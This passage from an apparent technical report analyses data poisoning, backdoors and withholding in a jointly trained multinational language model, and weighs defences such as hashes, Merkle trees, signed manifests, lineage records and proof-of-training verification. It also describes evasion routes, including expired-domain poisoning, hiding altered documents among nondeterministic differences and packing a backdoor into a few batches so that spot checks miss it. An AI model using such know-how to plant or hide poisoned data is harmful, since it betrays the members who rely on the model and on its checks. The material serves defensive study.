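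$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g, \qquad \Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\varepsilon$ are the parameters of the clean and poisoned models, $g$ is the extra pull of the poison, $H$ is the curvature of the training loss and $G$ is the curvature of the loss on clean test text. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number powers of $\varepsilon$ can appear under these assumptions. The fractional exponents they measured therefore mean that at least one assumption fails in real training.

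Their explanation is that the valley has many nearly flat directions, and training stops before the model has settled along them. Suppose the unlearned part of the clean data's lesson shrinks with training time $T$ as $T^{-r}$, while the poison's influence grows as $T^{s}$. Where the two effects balance, the exponent is $a = 2r/(r+s)$, which lies between 1 and 2 if $r$ is larger than $s$. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it assumes that real runs happen to stop near the balance point.

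An exponent above 1 would complicate any argument about blame. If $a$ is 2 and two contributors each deliver the same amount of the same junk, together they do four times the damage that either would do alone, and half of the total occurs only because both delivered junk.

The French text counted as poison because the test was in English, but in a multilingual joint corpus it would be an ordinary contribution from a French-speaking member. A model can get slightly worse at one member's language because another member's language took up some of the training. The experiment may also understate the harm from ordinary junk, because both poisons appeared as replies to a fixed trigger and the models could learn to keep them apart from normal text.

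### A worked case

Subramanyam and colleagues fitted a related formula and published constants that allow a worked example. They trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of English web text. In up to half of the documents, they replaced 50% of the tokens with random ones. Their formula for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

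where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $Q$ is the share of documents left intact. $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of data removes. One of their two fitting methods gave $B = 1{,}441.5$, $\beta = 0.396$ and $\gamma = 0.401$. The rise in perplexity then follows from the middle term alone:

| Documents corrupted | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
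|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 12.7% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 36.9% | 13.5% | 5.2% |

If a contributor supplies 5% of a 10-billion-token corpus and all of its data is corrupted in this way, perplexity would rise by about 0.3%. The experiments did not test a 5% level, so this estimate depends on the formula, which makes damage almost proportional to the poisoning rate when the rate is low. If the true exponent is above 1, as in Halder and colleagues' larger models, the rise would be smaller.

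The formula also shows how much clean data a corrupted corpus is worth. A corpus of size $D$ and quality $Q$ is equivalent to a clean corpus of size $D \times Q^{\gamma/\beta}$, where $\gamma/\beta$ is 1.01, so corrupting 5% of the documents does about as much harm as deleting them. Subramanyam and colleagues' language model therefore got almost nothing from a corrupted document, but it wasn't much worse off than if the document had never existed. They conclude that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality does, but they consider $\gamma$ without accounting for $\beta$.

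In a run the size of Latam-GPT's, with 297 billion tokens, 5% is about 15 billion tokens, which would waste one week of computing in a 20-week run. That would annoy the members who paid for the computers, but they would be unlikely to notice it in the finished model. This example extrapolates well beyond the evidence, which comes from a tiny model and 10 billion tokens.

Other researchers have also found that random junk does little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on web text with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. The gap narrowed when they compared models trained for the same number of steps on clean text, so some of the harm came from junk replacing useful text.

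Perplexity may not capture all the harm, though. Ru and colleagues also tried 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of tokens. This raised loss less than uniform noise did, yet average accuracy on four text-classification tests fell from 71.2% to 69.8% with a simple linear classifier on top of the model. Accuracy did not drop with a slightly more complex classifier, so the evidence is weak, but a project that monitored only perplexity could miss this kind of harm.

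### Damage in one field or one language

Making the joint model worse in general requires corrupting a large share of the corpus, but making it worse in one language requires corrupting a large share of only that language's text, which may be a small amount. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens in a joint corpus of 4.5 trillion. Corrupting a fifth of its text would take 200 million tokens, or about 0.004% of the corpus. If one state supplies nearly all the text in that language, capping each state's contribution at 5% of the corpus would not prevent that state from doing this.

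The same rate of corruption also does more harm in a small corpus. In the table, 10% corruption raises perplexity by 4.3% with 100 million tokens and by 0.7% with 10 billion. The harm is smaller for real languages in a shared model, because some of what the model learns in one language carries over to others. This helps less with facts that appear in only one language, such as a country's own case law.

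Halder and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this difference. They analysed a simplified regression model in which each example teaches one of many separate things. Clean examples dilute the poison when there are plenty for each thing, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm them when there are only a few. In one setting of the model, the damage is proportional to the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ when clean data is ample but to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when it is scarce. With scarce data, cutting the poisoning rate a hundredfold would therefore reduce the damage only tenfold. The analysis does not cover language models, but its scarce-data case resembles a small language or an obscure legal speciality.

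Averages hide this kind of damage. If a language makes up 1% of the test text and its perplexity rises by 30%, the overall perplexity rises by less than 0.3%. The 5% contributor's junk in the worked case causes about the same overall rise and would matter little to anyone, whereas a 30% rise in one language would matter a great deal to its speakers.

Subtly false text is even harder to find because it is fluent. A wrong limitation period in a ruling reads as smoothly as the right one, so the error barely affects perplexity. Someone will notice it only if they ask the model about that rule and know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that false claims implanted in pretraining could survive post-training, so members should not expect later training to correct such errors on its own.

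### What happens when a subject is missing

The best evidence on withholding comes from research on removing dangerous subjects from pretraining data. Some developers do this so that their models will know little about those subjects. A contributor that holds back good data could make the joint model similarly ignorant of useful subjects.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text while trying to preserve related knowledge such as biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, the filtering set back medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, and the effect grew with model size. The filtering did little harm to other abilities, so a model can do well in general and still be very weak in one field.

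If members discover after pretraining that a subject is missing, a short course of extra training may not be enough to restore it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered out text related to biological threats. According to *DETER* (2026), a later paper on suppressing chosen subjects during pretraining, the effect of this filtering can persist even when the model is fine-tuned to restore the knowledge.

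These experiments removed the subject from the whole corpus, but a contributor can withhold only its own data. Rathi and Radford also found that models learn from short passages inside documents about something else, which is why they filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. If one ministry of health withholds its clinical guidelines, the model will still learn about medicine from everyone else's textbooks, news and web pages. Withholding does serious harm only where the contributor has a near-monopoly on the material, as with national law, local history and the technical vocabulary of a small language.

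Nothing in the delivered files will be wrong, so inspecting them will not reveal that anything is missing. Members would have to compare the delivery with an independent record of what the contributor holds, such as a library catalogue or the numbering of a court's cases. Even if they found a gap, copyright, privacy or money could explain it. The state might also be withholding its best material to bargain for better access to the model.

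### What to compare the model with

Banerjee and Aarne expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to expose sabotage. When they wrote, they also thought states were unlikely to attempt it until AI became more important to weapons and infrastructure. They are probably right that large losses would be detected, since a model that had lost a tenth of its ability would worry its builders whatever the cause. Small losses are harder to detect because members first need to know how good the model should have been.

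One baseline is the training run's own history. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers save copies of a model during training and record its loss, so random changes to a finished model's parameters would show up as a sudden jump. This comparison doesn't reveal bad data that the operator has shuffled evenly through the corpus, because that data affects the run from the first day and causes no jump.

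Developers often predict how a large model will perform by training a few small models and extrapolating. If the small models learn from the same joint corpus, any bad data affects the forecast too, so a large model can match the forecast and still be damaged. To avoid this, members would need to train the small models on text they all trust, which may not exist for a language that only one contributor supplies.

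Halder and colleagues could measure small losses because they could compare every poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean one. A joint project won't train its largest model twice to find a difference of a third of a percent. It could, at some cost, train small models with and without a given contribution and compare them. But general benchmarks, which did not detect the poison in Hu and colleagues' models, are too coarse to measure small differences.

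Separate tests in each field and language would be more useful than one overall score. An experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows how to set them up. Researchers removed military subjects from a model's Wikipedia training data, then measured its loss separately on military text, on related subjects such as history and transport, and on general knowledge. If a joint model did badly on one country's law but well on related subjects, members would at least know to check the training data on that country's law.

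A model can score low on a test because it is unfamiliar with the format, even if it knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filtered models might be failing multiple-choice biology questions because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. They therefore trained the models on that format, with the biology removed, and concluded that the remaining weakness was most likely a lack of biology knowledge. The same check would suit a small language with few multiple-choice tests.

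Members without a matching model trained on clean data can easily detect sabotage only if it is large or if someone has already written a test for the damaged field.

### Malice or carelessness

Finding the damage does not show whether it was deliberate. Even a wealthy developer can collect a lot of junk data. Ru and colleagues note that the Chinese text used to build the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) for OpenAI's GPT-4o contained a considerable amount of nonsense. They blame junk of this kind on decoding errors, websites that block crawlers and pages that nobody maintains. A state archive with a small budget could easily contribute worse data without meaning to.

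Some of the junk in scraped web text may come from strangers who mean harm. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described people who publish misleading or corrupted material, hoping that future models will learn from it and become less useful. This is evidence of their intent, but not of any measured effect. Ru and colleagues' results suggest that random junk would need to make up a large part of the training data to matter much.

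The pattern of errors is a better clue to sabotage than their number. Bad scanning should damage tax rulings and divorce rulings about equally if they came from the same years and the same machines. If only the rulings on maritime borders contain wrong dates, carelessness is an unlikely cause. Members could also ask whether the contributor trained its own national model on the same files or on a cleaner version. Giving partners the worse copy is suspicious, although the motive may be selfishness rather than sabotage.

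A clever saboteur would spread a few errors throughout the data to hide the targeted ones, so the pattern of errors would be weak evidence of intent. A joint project would therefore be unwise to make its response depend on proving it. The members could agree in advance on how much corrupted or repeated text they will tolerate, and reject or give less weight to any delivery that exceeds the limit. Reviewers can estimate a corruption rate of several percent from a random sample of a few hundred documents, provided they can read the documents and recognise the errors. To detect withheld data, the members could agree on an inventory before the first delivery. If an archive has promised every appeal ruling since 2010 and the case numbers skip from 4,000 to 9,000, the other members can ask for the missing 4,999 rulings without accusing anyone.

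## Hashes, signed manifests and lineage records

An inventory agreed before the first delivery is of little use if the contributor can change the files afterwards. Suppose reviewers from two other members spend a month reading a sample of court rulings and find nothing wrong. Three months later, the operator starts training on files that have been stored on a server in the contributor's capital. The reviewers need to know that these are still the files they sampled. Cryptography can establish this with little effort and almost beyond doubt, but it can't show whether the files were safe in the first place.

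### How a hash fixes a file's contents

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A contributor can publish a hash as a *dataset commitment*, a short value that fixes the exact contents of a dataset without revealing them. If the contributor later hands over different data, its hash will not match the published one.

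Anyone who can guess a file's contents can check the guess by comparing its hash with the published one. If a state publishes hashes of its original rulings but delivers anonymised versions, an outsider could try each name on the electoral roll in an anonymised ruling until the hash matched. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper on valuing training data, describes the standard remedy of adding a secret random number (a *nonce*) before hashing. The outsider would then also have to guess the nonce, which is infeasible if it is long enough.

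### A Merkle tree over eight files

To check a single hash of a whole delivery, a member needs the whole delivery. That could mean several terabytes, including text the member isn't allowed to see. A Merkle tree lets the member check one document at a time.

Take eight files. The contributor hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This leaves four hashes. Repeating the step leaves two, and then one, the *root*, which serves as the commitment. With $H$ for the hash function and $\Vert$ for joining two values end to end, the path from the third file to the root is

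$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \Vert h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \Vert h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \Vert h_{5678})$$

To prove that the third file belongs to the set, the contributor supplies the file and the hashes $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The checker hashes the file to get $h_3$, uses the three equations in turn to compute the root, and compares the result with the published root, all without seeing the other seven files. Changing even one letter of the file would change $h_3$ and every hash computed from it, including the root.

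Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to the proof. A delivery of 260 million documents needs 28 hashes, because $2^{28}$ is about 268 million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 896 bytes long. Building the tree also takes little compute. If the documents average 20 kilobytes, one processor core running at 500 megabytes a second would hash them all in about three hours.

The hashes at the bottom of the tree should cover each document's description as well as its text. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies a Merkle tree to labelled sound recordings and includes each recording's identifier and label, so changing one label changes the root. If the hashes in a text corpus omitted the equivalent descriptions, someone could relabel a batch of scraped web pages as court rulings after the review without changing the root, and the operator might then give them the extra weight it reserves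 for its best material.

### What a signed manifest contains

Unlike a hash, a digital signature identifies who created it, provided the signer has kept its secret key safe. The signer uses this key to compute the signature from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. A *signed manifest* is a list of a contribution's files, with their hashes and descriptions, that the contributor has signed in this way.

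The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published minimum contents for an AI "software bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components. Most of the entries below adapt these minimum contents to a joint corpus.

| Entry | Example from a delivery of court rulings |
|---|---|
| Contributor, and whoever compiled the manifest | Ministry of justice; compiled by a scanning contractor |
| Version and date | Version 2, replacing version 1 |
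| Merkle root, hash function and number of documents | A 32-byte root; SHA-256; 1.2 million rulings |
| Origin and method of collection | Paper files from 14 courts; 30,000 rulings from a court website, with addresses and download dates |
| Processing steps and software | Text recognition, header removal and anonymisation, with program versions |
| Machine-generated text | None, or the model and method used |
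| Statistics | Rulings per court and year, average length |
| Licence and sensitivity | Public record; personal details removed |
| Known omissions | Family-court rulings, withheld for privacy |

The document count, the known omissions and the hash function are additions to the G7 list, which requires the hash function for models but not for datasets. The G7's example of a dataset hash is a single hash over the dataset file, so a member could not use it to check one ruling separately. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also binds usage quotas for the data into the manifest, though it covers only fine-tuning. Quotas would suit a joint corpus, where balancing the languages can double a document's weight.

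The contributor signs the dataset first. *AI Data Security* (2025) calls for another signature when the dataset arrives, and for anyone who later revises the data to sign the revision. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a joint project, signatures from the contributor and the operator on the same root would protect each from blame for poison the other introduced, whether before or after delivery.

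The NSA suggests using certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for who owns which key. States may not agree on an authority they all trust, but twenty members can exchange public keys in person. The NSA also recommends signatures that could withstand a quantum computer. These matter for a training corpus because a backdoor can stay dormant for years, and a member accused in 2040 might otherwise argue that somebody had forged its signature.

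Someone other than the contributor should also date the manifest, because the contributor could backdate a replacement. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), a paper on securing the AI supply chain, recommends recording dataset hashes before training in an append-only log, where entries can be added but not changed. If every member keeps a copy of the log, a contributor can't replace its manifest unnoticed or show one version to reviewers and another to the operator.

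The hashes of 260 million documents take up about 8.3 gigabytes, so each member can keep the full list even if the documents themselves stay elsewhere. A contributor can still delete a document, such as a ruling that a court orders removed, by erasing the text and its nonce but leaving the hash in the tree. The proofs for all the other documents will still work.

### Following a document through processing

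When software strips the page headers from a ruling, the cleaned text has a new hash with no visible connection to the old one. By the time the ruling is used for training, its text no longer matches the root that the contributor signed. A *lineage record* restores the connection by logging, for each step, the hash of the input, the program and its settings, and the hash of the output. Whoever ran the step signs the entry. The output hash of each step must match the input hash of the next.

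Each entry is an unverified claim until another member runs the same program on the same input and compares hashes. If the hashes match, the output is what the program produces, with no later edits by hand. But if the program produces slightly different text every time, the hashes will never match, and a contributor could hide 250 altered rulings among the ordinary differences.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a record of a training run should specify, including the dataset versions, code, software libraries, random seeds, processor type and drivers. A record of data processing should include much the same details, since any of them can change the output. How hard it is to repeat a step depends on what the step does.

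Cleaning that follows fixed rules is easy to repeat. If a clerk removes names by hand instead, the contributor can save the edits as a separate file, which a checker can read and apply to the original.

Whether deduplication removes a document depends on the rest of the collection. Software that looks for near-copies often uses random numbers to save time, so the record needs the random seed, the order of the documents and a list of everything deleted. The order also matters for security, because if the rule keeps the first of two near-copies, a member that delivers early could get an altered version of a treaty into the corpus in place of another member's accurate one.

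Machine translation is the hardest step to repeat. Many models generate words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in arithmetic between processors can change a word, and an online service may replace its model without notice. A project that can't make its translations repeatable should commit to the translated text as if it were a new original, and have someone compare the translation with the source.

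Tokenisation is simpler. The same tokeniser turns the same text into the same tokens, and anyone can usually decode them to see what text the model will be trained on.

A step that nobody can repeat leaves a gap in what members can verify. If they can rerun everything except the translation, they can confirm that the source text came from the archive's scans and that the tokens came from the translated files, but not that the translation is faithful to the source. Nobody can exactly reproduce the original scan either, because scanning the same page twice gives slightly different images. The earliest hash therefore identifies a scan, and members must rely on the contributor's account that the scan shows the judge's own words, unless someone goes to the archive and looks at the paper.

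Repeatable steps also let members inspect the program instead of its output. A cleaning script that inserts a jam recipe wherever it finds Judge Quince's name would run identically every time and pass every hash check. But an outside engineer can read a few hundred lines of code, which is impossible with 260 million documents. To rerun the script, the engineer also needs the original text, which some national laws would bar from leaving the country.

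### Web images that changed after someone listed them

The best-documented case of data changing between selection and use involves image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many makers of these datasets published only lists of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded the images later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and control what later users download from them.

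For $60, a research team could have taken control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. The team bought six expired domains for each of ten collections but set them to return only error messages, so it poisoned nothing. Over six months it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that a buyer could get for less than $1,000 in total.

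Publishing a hash of each image protects against an attacker replacing the images later. The downloader hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match. The hash has to be computed from the image itself. One LAION release had hashes of the addresses and captions, which would have stayed the same if an attacker had replaced the images.

The drawback of strict hash checks is false alarms. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. Nearly all of these mismatches were probably harmless, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and the team searched for signs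 that anyone had used the attack and found none.

More tolerant fingerprints ignore small changes, but attackers can design an image to match a given fingerprint. Text would have the same problem, because a fingerprint loose enough to ignore one altered sentence in a ten-page ruling could also miss a sentence containing a trigger.

A joint corpus can avoid most false alarms if contributors deliver the text itself instead of a list of web addresses, because redesigning a web page can change its hash. A few harmless conversions would still change the hash of a stored file. For example, computers can store é as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and the two look identical on screen but produce different hashes. Members would need to agree on one format before hashing.

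Hashes do not help against the study's other attack. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. The 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia comes from this attack. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when a given page will be copied.

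Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone would reach these rates in practice, because Wikipedia can limit rapid editing and block offenders. As a defence, they suggest waiting before finalising a snapshot. On English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A contributor that gathers text from the web could do the same. If a bad edit still gets into the snapshot, the snapshot's hash will be valid.

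### Why a valid signature does not make data harmless

The same thing can happen with any poison added before the files are hashed. Suppose a contributor's archive contains 250 invented rulings about Judge Quince. The contributor hashes every file, and the invented rulings get hashes like any others because the calculation uses only the bytes, not their meaning. The contributor then builds the tree and signs the root, and the signature is valid because it proves only that the holder of a certain key signed these bytes. The operator checks the files on arrival and again on the morning training begins, and everything matches both times, but the model still learns the backdoor.

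In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which cautions that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume dataset makers are honest and no insider has poisoned their lists. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is a stranger buying expired domains, but a joint project can't make it because one of the contributors may be the attacker.

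The signed pipeline in *Poisoned Acoustics* commits to the dataset only after processing the recordings. If someone flips a label before then, the root will include the false label and every later check will pass. The pipeline therefore doesn't eliminate the trust that the paper's two attacks exploited, although the paper presents it as doing so.

Lineage records can do more, but only if the data was poisoned after recording began. NCSC-NZ expects that a full history of a dataset will help people find poisoned data early. That should work if a clean earlier version exists and someone inserted the poisoned text between two logged steps. If poisoned documents, such as invented rulings, were already in the first batch of scans, the record will be complete and repeatable but will show no tampering.

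The accuracy of a manifest's descriptions depends on the person who wrote them. If an employee types "Scanned from the provincial court archive", a signature prevents others from changing the description without detection, but doesn't prove that it is true. A valid root also doesn't prove that the collection is complete. A root over 4,000 rulings is as valid as one over 9,000, so members would still need the agreed inventory to notice a gap.

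The NSA recommends that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate does not rule out compromised data, because a contributor may not know that its archive was hacked, or may lie.

### What signatures still make possible

If contributors sign their manifests before the review begins, they can't show reviewers one set of files and deliver another. Signing first also makes sampling audits more trustworthy, because reviewers can draw their sample after contributors have committed to the contents.

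Signatures also make it easier to assign responsibility. If someone finds a poisoned document in a delivery of 260 million, 28 hashes and a signature link it to the contributor that delivered it, and every member can check the link without trusting the operator. Banerjee and Aarne think fear of exposure restrains states, and signatures should add to that fear. However, the link proves only who delivered the document, not who wrote it, and somebody has to find the document first. A poisoned model's output doesn't show which files caused it.

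Once members know that some documents are bad, the manifest and lineage records help them find everything else that came from the same website, contractor or cleaning script. They can remove only those documents and compare the remaining hashes with the old list to confirm that nobody changed anything else. The trained model is harder to repair. If the operator logged when it used each batch, it can go back to a copy of the model saved before the first bad batch. For a contribution first used in week 14 of a 20-week run, that would mean repeating seven weeks of training. But if the operator shuffled the contribution through the whole corpus, the first bad document probably appeared on the first day, and the operator would have to repeat almost the entire run.

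Lineage records can also help show where the poison entered. Suppose a contributor logged the hash of each web page when it was downloaded and again after cleaning, and kept both versions. If the poison appears only in the cleaned text, it entered during the contributor's own handling. If the downloaded page already contains it, members can look for an independent copy from around the same date, perhaps in Common Crawl's archive. Finding the same poison in that copy would largely clear the contributor of tampering with its own, although the contributor might still have planted the text on the website.

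A clean independent copy would be harder to interpret. The contributor may have forged its download, or an attacker may have altered the page for a few hours or shown the contributor's crawler a different page from the one other visitors saw. Scanned archives often have no independent copy.

### Official guidance and current practice

Official guidance now covers most of these methods, although none of the documents here makes them compulsory. The 2025 NSA guidance is the most specific about data. It recommends storing every lasting change to an item as a new entry in a signed, append-only record. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the operator should abort the run and audit the entire database. A Merkle tree would make the audit much shorter, since an engineer can find a single altered file among 260 million in 28 steps by comparing stored hashes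 with recomputed ones from the root down.

The guidance is less helpful on web crawls. The NSA acknowledges that crawled data has no trusted original version to hash, and advises organisations without the resources to check it not to use it until better infrastructure exists. A joint project would struggle to follow this advice if its partners supplied only a small part of its text, as Latam-GPT's did.

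The guidance issued in 2026 adds more paperwork than new protection. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a bill of materials for AI systems, but describes full lineage tracking as still under development. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group followed in May with a list of minimum elements, which it calls voluntary, and accepts that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain. In July, CISA and partner agencies in several countries, including Australia, updated the equivalent list for ordinary software. The new elements include the author's signature and a hash of each component (ASD's ACSC, 2026). Software suppliers have had far longer than dataset makers to develop these habits, yet even their minimum list did not include either element until 2026.

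Large datasets have been slow to adopt hashes. Only two of the ten image collections that Carlini and colleagues first examined had cryptographic hashes of the images, and both were small sets of celebrity faces. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could check the hashes. Six larger collections published hashes after the team contacted the maintainers, but three others released after the study first appeared did not.

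Records of origin are also patchy for text. Akgül and colleagues cite an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used corpora. Banerjee and Aarne describe data auditing as significantly underdeveloped, and they include in it records of what data a developer used and where it came from.

A joint project could move faster than the makers of public datasets, because it can refuse any delivery that arrives without a manifest. But it can't obtain records that nobody kept, so if an archive scanned its rulings in 2009 and threw away the images, the lineage record can begin only with the oldest surviving text file.

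## Checking that the model was trained on the committed data

A signed manifest shows which files a contributor delivered, but the operator controls which files are used for training. After the members spend a year reviewing the joint corpus, the training site could add 250 documents of its own or swap a neighbour's history textbooks for different ones. Every hash and signature would still be valid, because the files they cover would be unchanged. The operator or someone on its staff would be responsible, but honest contributors could get the blame.

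Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that nobody can reliably tell from a large model alone whether it learned from a particular document. Repeating the training run would cost as much as the original, and even a faithful repeat would produce slightly different parameters because of tiny variations in processors' arithmetic. The members therefore need the operator to record evidence during training.

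### Proof-of-learning and proof of training data

Jia and colleagues proposed the first such method, *proof-of-learning*, in 2021 so that developers could show they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters) during training. A verifier picks a few stretches of the run, retrains from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the developer's.

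The verifier has to accept results that match only approximately. Attackers can exploit that tolerance, and *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, warns that longer stretches of training make this easier. An attacker can also choose a starting point close to the finished model, invent examples that push the parameters in a chosen direction, or join the checkpoints of two different runs. *PoLO* (2025) avoids these attacks by checking a chain of watermarks instead of replaying the training, but watermarks would not show members which documents the operator used.

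*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called *proof of training data*. An honest operator should pass the check with high probability, and an operator that names a false dataset should fail with high probability, even if it spends more computing on the forgery than on the original run. The operator gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The paper adds two useful tests to proof-of-learning but does not achieve a provable guarantee.

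One test ties the order of training to the dataset. A random seed determines the model's initial parameters and how the software shuffles the documents. Choi and colleagues compute this seed from the documents' hashes:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \Vert H(d_2) \Vert \cdots \Vert H(d_a) \Vert r\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents and $r$ is a random number that lets the operator run several experiments on the same data. Changing any document changes the seed and the whole shuffle, so an operator that has trained on one dataset has no practical way to find another whose shuffle fits the same checkpoints. Members who hold only the hashes can still recompute the seed.

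The other test uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to text it has just read. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the verifier calculates

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the operator trained on a court ruling between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, $M$ should jump at the eighth and then slowly fade. Choi and colleagues found this pattern, on average, in a GPT-2 model, and it was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than in a 70-million-parameter one. Testing 1% of the documents would take about 1.3% of the computing used for training. The test detected both invented checkpoints and runs that had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a stretch of training.

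### Why a small addition gets through

The overfitting test can't find documents the operator secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Every declared document will still show the expected jump.

Retraining a stretch of the run can reveal added data if there is enough of it. Choi and colleagues detected program code that they had added to one stretch of their GPT-2 run, where it made up 5% of about 490 million tokens, or about 25 million. The 420,000 tokens behind Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor would be less than 0.1% of such a stretch, and their effect could easily be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two runs on the same data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

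The verifier also has to check the right segment of the run. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training runs by spot checks, would catch a backdoor planted in a single segment only if it selected that segment, and the probability of selecting it was 1.5% to 12% in its experiments. The trainer must not learn early which segments will be checked. Once it knew the last selection, it could fabricate the rest of the run without risk of being caught.

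### A signed record of every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step (one batch of text and the update that follows) instead of one checkpoint per thousand steps. For each step, software running beside the training program writes a record containing short fingerprints of the batch, the parameters before and after the update, and the optimiser state (the running averages that many training algorithms carry from step to step). The software signs each record with a key that it uses only once, and each record includes a hash of the previous one, so removing or altering a record later would break the chain.

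Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the software first reduces them to a *sketch*. It multiplies each matrix of parameters, $\theta$, by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, and hashes the much smaller result. A change $\delta$ to one row of $\theta$ leaves the sketch unchanged only if $\delta Q = 0$. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter at least $l+1$ numbers in the row, where $l$ is the number of columns in $Q$, so an edit to only a few parameters will change the sketch.

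The records alone don't prove that the operator used the declared batch, so the software repeats the update for a small share of steps with that batch and compares the results. It selects these steps using a random number derived from each step's fingerprints after they are fixed, so the operator can't know in advance which steps will be replayed. Because the replays run on the operator's own machines, the other members don't need a supercomputer, though they might under Choi and colleagues' scheme.

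The record also contains hashes of all the short passages in each batch, so members can check whether a given text was included. A national library could confirm that the operator had used its books. If members found the invented rulings about Judge Quince and restarted training without them, anyone with copies of the rulings could check that the new run had left them out. The search finds only exact wording, so it could miss a lightly edited ruling.

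Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model across two processors took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. If the slowdown were the same at frontier scale, which nobody has tested, a 20-week run would take nearly four weeks longer. With 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always detected additions, omissions and swaps in the amounts known to make poisoning work. But these tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to detect.

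### The chance of catching false steps

If the operator falsifies $k$ steps and the software replays each step with probability $p$, the chance of replaying at least one false step is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| False steps | 1% of steps replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 34.4% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 91.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If an operator scattered 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, the software would probably replay at least one of those steps, even at the 1% rate. But the operator could concentrate the poison in fewer steps. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, Pythia learned a backdoor within four fully poisoned batches, and the software would have only a 3.9% chance of replaying at least one of four such steps. Concentrating the poison takes more of it in total, but that hardly matters to an operator that controls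 the training site. To raise the chance to 95%, the software would have to replay about 53% of all steps, which would increase the cost of the run by roughly half.

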